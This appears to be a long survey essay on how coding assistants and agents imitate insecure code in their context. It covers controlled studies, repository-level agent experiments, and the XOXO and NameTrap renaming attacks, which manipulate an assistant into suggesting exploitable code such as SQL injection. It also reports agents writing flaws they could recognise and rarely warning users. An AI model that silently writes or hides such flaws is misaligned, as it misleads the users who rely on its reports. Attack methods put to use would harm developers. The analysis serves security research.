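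A larger context doesn't reliably help. With one method that searches for similar code, the secure pass rate rose from 13.5% with no added code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. The largest contexts were more than twice as likely to contain an insecure example as those with 8,000 tokens. They also surrounded the safeguard with more code. In a separate test, moving the safeguard to the middle of the context lowered the secure pass rate by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and 5.9 points at 64,000.

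### What agents found for themselves

Yu and colleagues also ran two agents that chose what to read, Claude Code and SWE-agent (an open research agent), on all 145 tasks. The agents could explore and run the whole project but edit only the gap. With the same model, they wrote working code 2.7–7.1 percentage points more often than the best context-selection method. Their secure pass rate was about the same, differing by −1.3 to +0.5 points.

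The agents came across insecure examples more often than safeguards, and what they came across correlated with the code they wrote. On the 74 tasks with an insecure example, their code was correct but exploitable in 61.6% of the runs in which they read the example and 48.4% of the runs in which they didn't.

This evidence is observational, because the researchers didn't control which runs included the example. An example may be easiest to find in projects where the task is hard to do securely anyway. The 13.2-point gap is about twice the effect of the controlled insertion, and differences between tasks could account for some of the excess. The researchers also didn't track whether the example was still in the agent's context when it made its final edit.

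The pattern was similar for safeguards. Agents that found the safeguard and used it had a secure pass rate of 34.5%, compared with 12.7% for agents that never found it. But agents didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where they found it, and their secure pass rate in those cases was only 15.8%.

A task from OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, shows how similar code can mislead a model. Before the fix, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record, because the page that saved amendments didn't check for the right permission. The project checked for that permission only on a different page, in code that controlled access to a panel. The pages most like the unfinished one, which listed and printed amendments, had no check. The unfinished file checked a permission, but it was the wrong one and affected only the form's appearance.

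Six models attempted this task three times under each condition. With only the unfinished file, none of the 18 programs was secure. Methods that searched for similar code favoured the unchecked pages. Claude Code's selection included the page with the rule but placed it after the unchecked ones, and 3 of the 18 programs were secure. When the researchers supplied the expert-chosen context, 12 were secure, and another four checked the permission only after processing the request. Yu and colleagues picked this case because results differed more between conditions than on any other access-control task, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The unchecked pages were an unfinished part of the project, and nobody had planted them.

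### A study that found no significant effect

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey paper that also includes several of their own experiments. For one, they randomly chose 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions, covering 75 CWE classes, from a dataset that also contains the patched version of each.

Each of six models was given either the vulnerable or the patched version, then had to write a new function. Under the main prompt, the function had to solve a different problem in a different domain, using the same programming style without copying the exact logic. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw as the vulnerable original.

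| Model | Flawed after a patched example | Flawed after a vulnerable example | Difference, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | +1.0 | 0.920 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | +4.5 | 0.419 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | +3.0 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | +5.5 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 | 0.689 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% | +3.0 | 0.617 |
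| Average | 45.4% | 48.7% | +3.3 | |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of example had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models resist reproducing vulnerabilities from a single example, and they see this as a reason for confidence when assistants read untrusted code.

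The data don't justify concluding that the example had no effect. All six models wrote flawed code more often after the vulnerable example. If the example made no difference and each model's result were an independent coin toss, all six would shift in that direction only once in 64 times. The results weren't independent, since all the models saw the same 200 functions, but the pattern is still a reason to look more closely before ruling out an effect.

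### Why the results differ

One reason is that the study by Wu and colleagues was too small to detect an effect like the one in CASE-Bench. For two groups of *n* programs with a flaw rate near *p*, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a flaw rate of 45% and 200 programs per group, this comes to 14 percentage points. If the true effect were 6.3 points, the test for any one model would detect it at most about one time in four.

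Across the six models, 545 of 1,200 programs were flawed after patched examples and 584 of 1,200 after vulnerable ones. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to +7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one the size of CASE-Bench's. Wu and colleagues used a test that treats the two groups as unrelated. A test that compared the two versions of each function as a pair would probably have been more sensitive.

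The figures in their paper's text and table also don't match. According to the text, in an average of 47.8 cases per model, the model produced a flaw only after seeing the vulnerable example, and in 31.2 only after seeing the patched one. Wu and colleagues describe this as symmetrical, but it implies a difference of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 in their table. If the figures in the text are right, the evidence for an effect is much stronger than the paper suggests.

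The method of detecting flaws may have hidden part of an effect as well. Suppose that a judge correctly flags a share *h* of flawed programs and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones. The difference it reports between two groups will then be

$$\text{measured difference} = (h-f)\times\text{true difference}$$

A hypothetical judge that catches 75% of flaws and wrongly flags 35% of sound programs would shrink a true difference of 6.3 points to 2.5. In another experiment in the same paper, the six models classified real C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not. They scored only 0.61–0.66 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed flaws and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The judge's task in the single-example experiment was easier, because its prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Still, false alarms might help explain why it found that flaw in 45% of functions written for an unrelated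 purpose.

CASE-Bench used exploits, which produce few false alarms. But imperfect detection can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues found a clear effect even with static analysis.

The age of the models is a poor explanation, because newer models do not seem to have learned to resist insecure examples. Yu and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.4, but Sun and colleagues saw a far larger effect in the still newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Its secure pass rate was 91.0% when closely analogous code in the project was secure and 42.0% when that code was insecure. Results also differed between studies for the same model. GPT-4o produced more defects with the commented-out code in the study by Huang and colleagues, but it had the smallest difference of the six models in the table above.

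Of the remaining explanations, I think the most likely main reason is the example's relevance to the task, alongside the small sample. The commented-out code was the original answer to the task, and its effect was large. In CASE-Bench, the example came from the same project and processed the same untrusted input. The main prompt in the study by Wu and colleagues asked for a function in another domain, where the original flaw might not have fit. For example, a model writing a function that formats a date has little opportunity to repeat a missing permission check.

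There is some evidence against this. Wu and colleagues also used three prompts to ask for code closer to the example. In one, they told the model to use exactly the same techniques and to mirror the example's input validation, which would seem to encourage it to copy the flaw. They report consistent outcomes across all the prompts, but their table doesn't give separate results for each, so it's hard to tell whether there was a small effect.

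None of these experiments isolates the effect of relevance, the method of detection or the age of the models. The studies differ in all three, as well as in programming languages and in what they compared the insecure example with. We can estimate only the effect of sample size from the published figures. CASE-Bench would be a good basis for a test of relevance. Researchers could keep its tasks, models and exploits, and replace each insecure example with one that has the same type of flaw but comes from a less closely related part of the project or from another project.

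## Agents that copy flaws already in a repository

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose what the model would read. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, instead gave coding agents whole repositories to explore (November 2026). They kept the tasks the same and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Every agent wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The difference was 5 to 12.5 percentage points when agents could have ignored that code, and 25 to 49 points when the task depended on the surrounding project.

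### New web applications beside old ones

The first experiment used backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Each workspace held some finished applications and a folder for a new one. The agent received a short description of the new application and a formal specification of the requests the application had to answer. One task was to write TemplateForge, a service for storing, searching and filling in text templates. The agent didn't need the existing applications for this, and the default prompt didn't mention them.

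The 96 tasks consisted of writing 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. They covered seven CWE classes, including SQL injection, path traversal and poorly protected credentials. For each run, the researchers placed up to five other applications beside the new one, choosing only those that could have at least one of the same types of flaw.

To make the neighbours, two language models wrote 20 versions of each application in each framework. The researchers kept the version that came closest to passing its functional tests and repaired it until it passed them all. They also prepared a patch for each type of flaw, so each neighbour had a secure version with all the patches and an insecure version with none. The two versions worked equally well and were nearly identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the flaws much better than CASE-Bench's control with irrelevant code.

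The three agents were GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5, both running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Each attempted every task three times per condition, producing 288 programs with insecure neighbours, 288 with secure neighbours and 288 with none.

### Twenty pairs of tasks in C and C++

The second experiment used real projects from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory-safety flaws. These flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

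Sun and colleagues needed tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project. They first selected the 804 flaws whose official fix changed a single function. An automatic text comparison found similar code for 253 of these. They then reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from five projects: FFmpeg, Ghostscript, libxml2, OpenSC and c-blosc2.

For each task, the agent had to replace code that had been removed from around the flaw. It was given a description of what the code should do, which didn't mention the flaw. Its attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer crashed the program.

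Each task came in a secure and an insecure version. If most of the similar code in the project was insecure, the original project served as the insecure version, and the researchers rewrote the insecure code to create the secure one. If most of it was secure, they did the reverse. To confirm that these edits didn't change whether a given answer was secure, they built both versions with the original flawed code in the gap, and again with the official fix. In both versions, the crash had to occur with the flawed code and disappear with the fix.

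For example, in a task from OpenSC, which handles smart cards, the agent had to finish a function that finds an unused path for a new file on one kind of card. A function for another kind of card, MyEID, did nearly the same job. In the secure version of the project, the MyEID function first checked that there was room to make the path longer, but the insecure version lacked this check.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the MyEID function in both versions and copied its logic into the gap. The new code therefore included the check in the secure project but not in the insecure one, where the test input crashed the program. Before each edit, the agent said it would reuse the MyEID logic. Yu and colleagues similarly observe that, for the GIF reader in their study, the search that found a safeguard could equally have found an unchecked function.

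### How the study measures security

Sun and colleagues use a secure pass rate like the one defined earlier, but write it so that the context appears in the formula. For a context *C*, it is

$$\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim A(C,t,p)}\left[\text{pass}_t(y)\times\prod_{v\in V(t)}\text{sec}^{v}_{t}(y)\right]$$

Here *y* is a program that the agent *A* writes for task *t*, given the context and any extra instructions *p*. The term pass is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. *V(t)* is the set of flaw types that the researchers test for, and sec is 1 if the program resists all the exploits for type *v* and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies these terms, one failure makes the score 0. A web application that works and withstands SQL injection and path traversal, but stores passwords unprotected, scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

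The two 𝔼 symbols stand for averages, one over an agent's attempts at a task and one over all tasks. Every task gets the same number of attempts, so the result is the share of all programs that succeed.

Write *R*⁺ for a repository whose similar code is secure, *R*⁻ for one where it is insecure and *R*⁰ for one with no similar code. The difference between secure and insecure then splits into two parts:

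$$\underbrace{\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{+})-\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{-})}_{\text{gap}}=\underbrace{\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{+})-\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{0})}_{\text{gain from secure code}}+\underbrace{\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{0})-\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(R^{-})}_{\text{loss from insecure code}}$$

The researchers measured both parts in the web experiment. In the C and C++ projects, they measured only the gap, because they couldn't remove the similar code without breaking the project.

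### A small effect and a large one

With insecure neighbours, the agents' secure pass rate for web applications fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. Secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points, so the average gap was 7.8 points. The published percentages, together with the 288 programs per condition, give these approximate counts:

| Agent | Loss with insecure neighbours | Gain with secure neighbours | Gap |
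|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 4.5 points (13 programs) | 1.4 points (4) | 5.9 points (17) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.1 points (6 programs) | 2.8 points (8) | 4.9 points (14) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 points (10 programs) | 9.0 points (26) | 12.5 points (36) |

These losses are small enough that chance could explain a good part of them. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them. The three agents together wrote 864 programs per condition. If those programs were independent, a 95% interval for the average loss would be at most 3.4 ± 4.7 points, which includes zero. The interval for the 7.8-point gap would run from about 3 to 12.5 points, so the gap is better established than the loss. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both conditions used the same tasks.

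The effect was much larger in C and C++, where Sun and colleagues added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All five agents did worse in the insecure version, by 35.4 percentage points on average.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. It attempted each of the 20 tasks five times in each version, or 100 runs per version:

| Outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar code secure | Similar code insecure |
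|---|---|---|
| The project builds and the known input doesn't trigger the flaw | 91 | 42 |
| The attempt fails | 9 | 58 |

That is 49 fewer successes on the same tasks. The failures include any attempts that didn't build or ran out of time, so at most 58 programs in the second column were flawed.

Five attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so 100 runs provide less information than 100 separate tasks would. In the extreme case where all five attempts always had the same outcome, the sample would effectively be 20 runs per version, and a rough 95% interval for the gap would be 24 to 74 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although its exact size is uncertain.

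We should compare the 35.4-point gap with the web experiment's 7.8-point gap, not its 3.4-point loss. Sun and colleagues think the C and C++ gap is larger because agents have to use the surrounding code to complete those tasks. Two other differences between the experiments may also contribute. A web application had to resist exploits for several types of flaw, and an agent might fail on one that had nothing to do with the neighbouring code. In C and C++, the only exploit targeted the weakness that the researchers had added to or removed from the similar code. That code was also much closer to the answer, sometimes close enough to copy almost word for word.

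The larger gap therefore applies to cases where a close template exists. During selection, similar code turned up for 31% of the single-function flaws, and the researchers kept about 40% of the cases they reviewed. If the unreviewed cases passed at the same rate, around one in eight single-function flaws would have a suitable template. This is only a rough estimate, because cases also had to meet other conditions, such as the repository containing enough information for an agent to avoid the flaw.

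The figure is also consistent with the smaller effect in CASE-Bench, which added one insecure example but left the relevant safeguard in the context. Here, the researchers changed the similar code that might have contained the safeguard.

Without a neutral version of the C and C++ projects, we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from insecure code and how much is help from secure code. In the web experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from secure neighbours than it lost from insecure ones, and the same may be true of its 49 runs. There was also no human baseline. Programmers copy from neighbouring files too, and might do just as badly on these tasks.

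### House style, warnings and reminders

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a developer asks for consistency with the project, as vendors advise. They added a short instruction to the prompt asking the agent to explore how the repository organises its code and follow the same structure and style. Another instruction told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to copy bugs from it. They also tested a general reminder to follow security best practices, which didn't mention existing code.

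| Instruction in the C and C++ tasks | Secure-insecure gap across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39–55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11–32 points |

The request for house style widened the gap for every agent. The warning about existing code and the security reminder each narrowed it for every agent but never closed it. The reminder worked better for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sun and colleagues didn't test the two together.

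The one-sentence security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's successes from 91 to 100 out of 100 in the secure version of the projects, and from 42 to 68 out of 100 in the insecure version. The remaining 32 failures were on tasks that the agent, given the same reminder, always completed securely when the similar code was secure.

In the web experiment, asking for house style increased both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. GLM 5.3's loss rose from 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points. Compared with no instruction, the warning about existing code brought Claude Opus 5 back to its level without neighbours, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

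All three agents also benefited less from secure neighbours when given the warning than when asked to follow house style. Sun and colleagues infer that caution makes agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell secure patterns from insecure ones. A team that uses such a warning may therefore lose some of the benefit of its own secure code.

The general reminder made web applications considerably more secure even without neighbours, which suggests that the agents already knew much of what was needed but didn't apply it by default. When the researchers combined the reminder with a request for house style, insecure neighbours still lowered the secure pass rate of all three agents, while secure neighbours added little or nothing to it.

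### Flaws that don't fit the task

Sun and colleagues also gave the agents neighbouring services whose flaws couldn't occur in the new service. For example, every neighbour might run system commands unsafely, while the new service never runs them at all. If insecure code made an agent careless in general, the new service should still get worse in other ways.

The researchers asked the agents to follow house style to make any influence from neighbouring code as strong as possible. Even so, neighbouring code with irrelevant flaws caused only small changes, and these went in different directions for different agents.

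A more detailed test used neighbours that had one type of flaw but were otherwise secure. That flaw became more common in the new applications, with the biggest increases for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Changes in the other types of flaw were again small and inconsistent.

The agents seem more likely to have copied the flaws than to have inferred that the project's author was generally careless, although they may have inferred something narrower, such as how this project handles passwords or file paths. The web experiment couldn't reliably detect effects of a few points, so it doesn't rule out a slight general decline.

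The results also support the earlier suggestion that an example's relevance matters, which would help explain why the *SoK* experiment showed no significant effect.

When the researchers asked for house style, increasing the number of relevant neighbours from one to five increased both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones for all three agents. This fits the idea that examples add up as evidence, but two data points are too few to show how the effect changes with each added example.

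### Agents recognised flaws they had just written

An agent might copy a flaw because it doesn't know that the code is dangerous. To check, Sun and colleagues went back to insecure C and C++ projects in which GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written flawed code. In one continuation of each conversation, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In a separate continuation, they asked why it had written the code that way.

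| Response | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw in review | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| Said it had followed similarly flawed code | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

A review counted only if it named the specific flaw, so vague warnings didn't help an agent's score. An explanation counted only if the agent explicitly said that it had followed another piece of code, and that code had a similar flaw.

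The samples were small. The researchers used at most 60 runs per agent and kept only the flawed programs. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are each based on 33 programs, so one program changes the result by about 3 percentage points.

Both questions covered the same programs, so for at least 46% of them on average, the agent must have named the flaw in one conversation and said in the other that it had followed flawed code. Ignorance is unlikely to explain why the agent wrote the flaw into these programs, because it could recognise the flaw when asked to look for bugs.

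Because of this gap between reviewing and writing, Sun and colleagues propose that harnesses add a review step before an agent finishes. They didn't measure how well this would work, and an agent that finds a bug still has to fix it correctly. They also asked agents only about programs they knew were flawed, so we don't know how often the agents would report bugs in secure ones. Frequent false alarms would make a review step much less useful.

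Agents rarely warned users about flaws in the code they had just written. Two language models independently judged the final messages that agents sent after writing flawed code, before anyone asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A user who reads only the final message would therefore rarely learn of the flaw, even though the agent could often have found it if asked.

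### How far to trust the agents' explanations

The 76.5% figure directly measures how often imitation caused a flaw only if the agents' explanations are accurate, and researchers disagree about how far we can rely on them.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such explanations plausible but "questionably faithful". A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. It may also produce a coherent reason because the user seems to want one. "I followed the existing convention" is a respectable reason for a coding choice, and an agent can easily give it when the file it opened is still in the conversation.

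Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with the reasons. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different case. The researchers measured how much the explanations improved these predictions, as a share of the possible improvement:

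$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 25%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11–37% and helped more than explanations written by other models. Explanations therefore seem to contain information about a model's behaviour, at least for short yes-or-no questions. But 5–15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. Nobody has shown that the same rates apply to code.

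The controlled comparison in the study by Sun and colleagues is much better evidence of imitation than the agents' explanations are. When the researchers changed only the similar code, the security of the new code also changed. The explanations are consistent with that result and make it easier to understand, but they aren't a reliable way to identify which of the flawed programs would have been secure in a different repository.

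### Code the models may already know

The C and C++ projects are public, so the models had probably seen versions of them in training. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes the code in CyberGym as part of the training data of most leading models.

Sun and colleagues looked for signs that agents were retrieving or recalling the project's original code. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve it in 50% of its runs, compared with at most 3.5% for any other agent. Every attempt failed because the agents had no network access. In 64% of its runs, GLM 5.3 stated in its reasoning that it remembered the original code or was trying to. The other models' reasoning wasn't readable, so they may have done the same undetected.

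An agent that remembers a project's official fix may write secure code whatever the repository contains, which would narrow the gap between the project's two versions, while an agent that remembers the older, flawed code may fail in both. But familiarity with the project alone can't explain why the same agent succeeded much more often when the similar code was secure, because each pair of tasks came from the same project.

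Agents seem to recognise known flaws less consistently than one might expect. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, agents searched for known flaws in neighbouring versions of the same projects. Two consecutive versions of one networking library behaved identically and had the same flaw, but the agent found it in only one.

The absolute success rates are therefore hard to apply to private code that no model was trained on. The size of the gap is also uncertain there, because an agent with no memory of a project might depend more on the code it reads.

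### From accidental flaws to planted ones

Sun and colleagues didn't test an attacker, although they expect planted code to work through the same mechanism. In some of their insecure projects, the agents faced nearly the same situation as they would with planted code. Where most of the similar code was secure, the researchers removed safeguards from working code to create the insecure version, and the agents then wrote less secure code than before.

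However, the researchers could edit the repository freely, and they had already selected tasks for which similar code existed. An attacker would usually have to guess what a developer will ask for.

### Whether flaws would keep spreading

Sun and colleagues also predict, more broadly, that security may steadily decline as agents write more code and people review less of it. Once a project accepts a flawed contribution, agents can use it as a template for later ones, and each copy gives future agents another bad example. A single flaw from a careless developer, a weaker model or an attacker could start the process.

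This is a projection, because each agent in the study made one contribution to a repository the researchers had prepared, and no agent built on another's flawed code.

A simple calculation shows what the prediction depends on. Suppose that agents carry out *k* similar tasks while a flaw is in the project, that the flaw raises the chance of another flaw by *d* in each task, and that a share *s* of the new flaws gets past review. Each flaw then leads to an average of

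$$r=k\times d\times s$$

new ones. If *r* is below 1, the process dies out, and one original flaw produces 1/(1 − *r*) flaws in total, including itself. If *r* is above 1, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes.

If *d* is 0.35, close to the average gap in C and C++, and half of the new flaws get past review, then four similar tasks give an *r* of 0.7, and one flaw becomes about 3.3. With six similar tasks, *r* is 1.05 and the flaws multiply. The study gives only a rough idea of *d*, and the numbers for tasks and review are invented. The 0.35 is probably too high for most projects, because it comes from selected tasks and includes the benefit of secure code.

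The calculation also leaves out the secure patterns that agents copied. A repaired function can become a template too, so Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix known flaws before giving agents new tasks. Whether a project gets better or worse will depend on the mix of secure and insecure code that agents find there.

Studies of longer sequences give the prediction some support, although most don't measure security. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents series of three tasks from real Python projects. The agents did each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their completion rate on these tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. In one case, an agent reused faulty logic from its first change and failed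 a task it had solved when starting from the developers' code.

The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all the tests so far and hadn't already solved the next task. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs, because a team can require changes to pass tests, but less so for security, because correct but exploitable code would also pass them.

Code quality can decline as well. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements changed. In 77% of the sequences, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. Asking for better quality made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline. Code like this may be harder to review, but the researchers didn't test it for security flaws. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, the share of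 repeatedly revised programs in which static analysis finds more flaws at the end than at the beginning.

Many of the problems that AI tools introduce into real projects appear to go away. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used static analysis to examine 302,600 changes that AI tools made to 6,299 public repositories. The tools introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the issues the researchers could track, including minor style issues, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

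About three-quarters had therefore disappeared, which limits how long most of them could serve as examples. But the rate was almost the same for issues more than nine months old, so some stay in place long enough for agents to read them many times. Liu and colleagues didn't examine whether new issues resembled older ones nearby, so their data can't show how much of the increase came from copying.

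## Harmless-looking code edits that change an assistant's suggestions

Sun and colleagues studied flaws that were visible in the repository, where a reviewer could find and repair them. XOXO, the renaming attack by Štorek and colleagues, adds no such flaws. The attacker changes only names in shared code, so the program behaves exactly as before. But an assistant that reads the renamed code may write flawed code for another developer where it would have written sound code with the original names.

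Programmers call an edit like this behaviour-preserving. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines this strictly to mean that, on every possible input, the edited program returns the same value or raises the same error, with the same visible effects. Nobody can try every input to a large program, so the paper's practical test is whether the project's tests all give the same results as before. Developers often rename things to make code easier to read, so a reviewer has little reason to object to another rename.

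### The attacker's position

The attacker in XOXO is a contributor with commit rights who can't touch a colleague's computer, request or assistant. The attacker has to predict what the colleague will ask for and which existing code the assistant will read. Planned features in an issue tracker give some clues. Organisations also tend to standardise on a few assistants and models, so the attacker can set up a private copy and look for names in the code that lead the assistant to suggest flawed code. Once the project accepts the edit, colleagues receive it with their next update.

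The colleague then makes an ordinary request and gets an insecure answer. Even provenance tracking, which records the source of each piece of context, would lead an investigator to a file with nothing wrong in it.

### Tests on eight models

Štorek and colleagues tested the idea on models rather than complete products. Each prompt contained a short Python task and three solved problems from the same benchmark. The researchers picked the solved problems at random and presented them as functions from the same project. An automated search then changed names in those three functions until the model's answer was wrong or the search reached its limit on attempts. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt should have produced the same answer each time.

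For ordinary bugs, the search succeeded if the model first wrote a correct program and then one that failed at least one test. The average attack success rate on two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, was 83.67%. Rates ranged from 40.69% for GPT-4.1 to 99.89% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small open model, both on MBPP+.

For vulnerabilities, the new program had to pass all the functional tests and fail at least one security test. The average was 52.26%, and individual models ranged from 23% to 67%. Both averages count the six open models twice because the researchers tried two versions of the search on them. Counting each model once, with its better result, changes each average by less than one percentage point.

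Many of the bugs would be easy to miss. For 49% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, for example, wrote a function that correctly differentiated every polynomial except constants.

### What the percentages count

These rates cover only the tasks that the model solved without interference. For GPT-4.1, that was 132 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and the search broke 108 of those solutions (81.82%).

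This matters much more for the vulnerability results, which come from a small benchmark. ARISE Lab's *CWEval-bench* has only 25 Python tasks, and the models solved between 36% and 52% of them securely before the attack. The published percentages imply these approximate counts:

| Model | Tasks first got right, out of 25 | Attack success rate | Answers that became vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 10 | 40.0% | 4 |
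| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 50.0% | 6 |
| Codestral 22B | 12 | 60.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 9 | 64.4% | 6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 12 | 66.7% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 48.9% | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 12 | 48.3% | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 13 | 23.1% | 3 |

The table uses the simpler version of the search for every model except GPT-4.1, which the researchers attacked only with the stronger one. The figures for the open models are averages over five runs.

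In total, about 45 of 90 secure answers became vulnerable. A single task moves a model's rate by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's rate, 4 out of 10, runs from 12% to 74%. Pooling the models reduces the uncertainty less than 90 independent answers would, because all the models attempted the same 25 tasks.

The rates also describe the outcome of a long search, not the effect of a typical edit. On average, an attack took 20 to 501 queries to the model for a bug and about 2,900 to 5,900 for a vulnerability. If each attempt has a small chance *q* of producing a flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

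$$1-(1-q)^{N}$$

With 4,000 attempts, this reaches 50% when *q* is about 1 in 5,800. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are easier to break than others, but a success rate near 50% can occur even if almost every individual renaming is harmless.

### Missing checks and the Copilot demonstration

The vulnerable programs covered 17 CWE classes. Štorek and colleagues examined three cases closely, two from GPT-4.1 and one from Claude, and found that the models had mostly left out or weakened a defence. One program no longer rejected line breaks in text meant for a web response's headers, which could let an attacker alter the response. Another inserted a username into a web page without making it safe to display. The third checked a link's destination too loosely, so a lookalike address could pass.

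In each case, the altered name belonged to a function that did a different job from the one the model was writing. The new programs worked and contained nothing that looked suspicious. A reviewer would have to realize that a check was missing to notice the problem.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot in a small web application. Renaming one variable changed Copilot's suggestion from a safe database search to one open to SQL injection. The result held over several sessions, and also when the variable was in a different file. Copilot's filter for insecure suggestions didn't stop it.

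This shows that the attack could work on a real product, though the evidence comes from only one application and one request. The altered name was also somewhat related to the task, so its influence is less surprising than that of the unrelated names in the benchmark. Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub before publication. Their later tests suggest that GitHub has fixed this case, but other names might still work.

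### How practical the attack is

One obstacle is the number of queries the search needs. For Claude, the average was 4,690 queries per attack on a vulnerability task. If that average includes the failed attacks, the search made about 47,000 queries for four successes. An attacker with a budget could afford this, especially for a valuable target, but it is a lot of work for a flaw that appears only if a colleague makes the expected request.

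The more serious obstacle is that the attacker must reproduce the victim's context. In the benchmark, the search tested its edits on the same prompt that was under attack. A coding agent assembles a much longer context over many steps, and it may open different files on two runs of the same task. Štorek and colleagues expect larger and more relevant contexts to strengthen the attack, since the three functions in their prompts were mostly irrelevant to the task. They may be right, but a longer context is also harder to predict, and they acknowledge that an edit that works in one context may fail in another.

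The prompt's instructions to match the naming conventions and style of the provided functions, and to reuse those functions if possible, probably helped the attack too. A similar instruction increased the influence of existing code in the study by Sun and colleagues. The XOXO benchmark tests don't show how well the attack would work without these instructions.

It is unclear whether randomness in a model's answers makes the attack easier. Štorek and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, and concluded that it does. The success rate for vulnerabilities rose from at most about 28% to 83%, and the average number of queries fell to 1,456. However, a model with this setting can write a secure program on one attempt and an insecure one on the next from the same prompt. A fair comparison would send the unedited prompt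 just as many times and count the flaws.

Finally, the models are old. The two commercial ones date from October 2024 and April 2025, and the open ones have at most 33 billion parameters. All answered from a single prompt and could not explore a project or run tests.

### A follow-up on 2026 agents

The closest follow-up, *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested six agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The researchers took Python files from popular projects, removed code that static analysis had flagged, and asked the agents to fill the gaps. Like XOXO, the attack changes only names. But here the attacker picks names that make an insecure choice look normal for the project, and publishes the file for others to download, so they don't need commit rights to the victim's project.

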